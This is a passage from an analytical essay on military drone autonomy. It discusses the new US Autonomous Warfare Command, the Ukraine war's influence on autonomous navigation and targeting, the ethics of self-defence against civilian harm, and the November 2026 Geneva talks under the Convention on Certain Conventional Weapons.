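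The United States is making a larger change. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he named Ukraine in the speech, but the lesson he drew from it was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". That is an argument for buying and improving equipment quickly, and it would apply to piloted drones as well. Vincent also pointed to drone warfare in the Middle East. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin work. The article does not mention Ukraine, and the mission it quotes is to build cheap unmanned equipment in quantity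 and to win "the cost exchange". Ukraine is therefore one of several stated reasons for the command, whose mission involves less autonomy than its name suggests.

Work on military autonomy began before 2022. Tucker (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the new command is "not starting from scratch". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012 and Project Maven from 2017, and diplomats had been arguing about such weapons for most of a decade before the invasion. The war has given this effort combat data, customers and urgency, and has very likely sped up work on navigation, recognition and last-mile guidance. There is much less evidence that it has done the same for weapons that choose their own targets. Russia and Ukraine have both tested them, but there is little evidence that other states are building them because of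 the war.

### Survival and its limits

UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* discusses how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. The outlet has the Ukrainian government's backing, so it is not neutral, but the self-defence case is serious. Russia has more soldiers and is automating its own weapons. A Ukrainian drone pilot has to work close enough to the front to be killed, and each task that software takes over can keep someone further back. CSIS called removing soldiers from combat an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces. On this view, a rule that only Ukraine followed would lead to more Ukrainian deaths without saving anyone else.

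Critics answer that the software makes mistakes and that these will harm civilians. The Lancet that swerved into debris harmed nobody as far as the footage shows, but in a village it might have hit a shed with a family behind it. Vehicles are also easier to identify than people. A tank has a distinctive shape, but a farmer and a soldier may look alike, and a soldier who is surrendering looks much like one who isn't. CSIS opens its study with a captured Russian who saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. The laws of war protect soldiers from the moment they surrender, so a drone that picks its own targets would have to recognise when someone is surrendering.

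People make these mistakes too. Pilots get tired and frightened, and CSIS found that software could sometimes recognise decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. The fair comparison is between the software and an exhausted operator watching a poor video feed. A success rate of 70 or 80 per cent does not settle this comparison, because it measures only whether drones reached their targets, not whether those targets were lawful.

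The self-defence case is strongest for the functions that Ukraine already uses. The big improvement in CSIS's figures came from autonomous navigation, and an army can get most of that benefit while a person still chooses the target. Interceptor drones are also a fairly easy case, because nobody can carefully assess each target when hundreds of attack drones arrive in one night, and shooting them down endangers few civilians, although falling wreckage can still hit people. The argument is weaker when the target is a person on the ground, because the human decision protects civilians and surrendering soldiers, who are entitled to the same protection whichever army is defending its country.

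The need for speed may erode human control over strikes even if no one chooses to give it up. Ukraine aims to keep a human in the loop, but Tsvok told Hunder that AI systems could eventually outpace people. If Russia strikes within seconds of finding a target, a Ukrainian commander who waits a minute for approval may lose the drone, the crew or both. The best argument for rules that bind both sides is that neither army can easily solve this problem through its own restraint.

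### Geneva, November 2026

States tried to start work on such rules at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified and that already has five protocols on particular weapons. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations to limit machines that kill without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

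*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the last night of talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the protocol had become a "framework protocol", and after more concessions it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

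Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, though the final objections he describes were Russia's. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty.

The states agreed to draw up a consensus text by 2028. They did not decide whether it will be binding or prohibit anything, and Russia and the United States can each block a binding text or any prohibition. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. Two more years of war could make them common. It is also unclear whether the rules would cover a drone whose target a person chose before the radio link failed, the kind of autonomy the Russian and Ukrainian armies have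 worked hardest to get.
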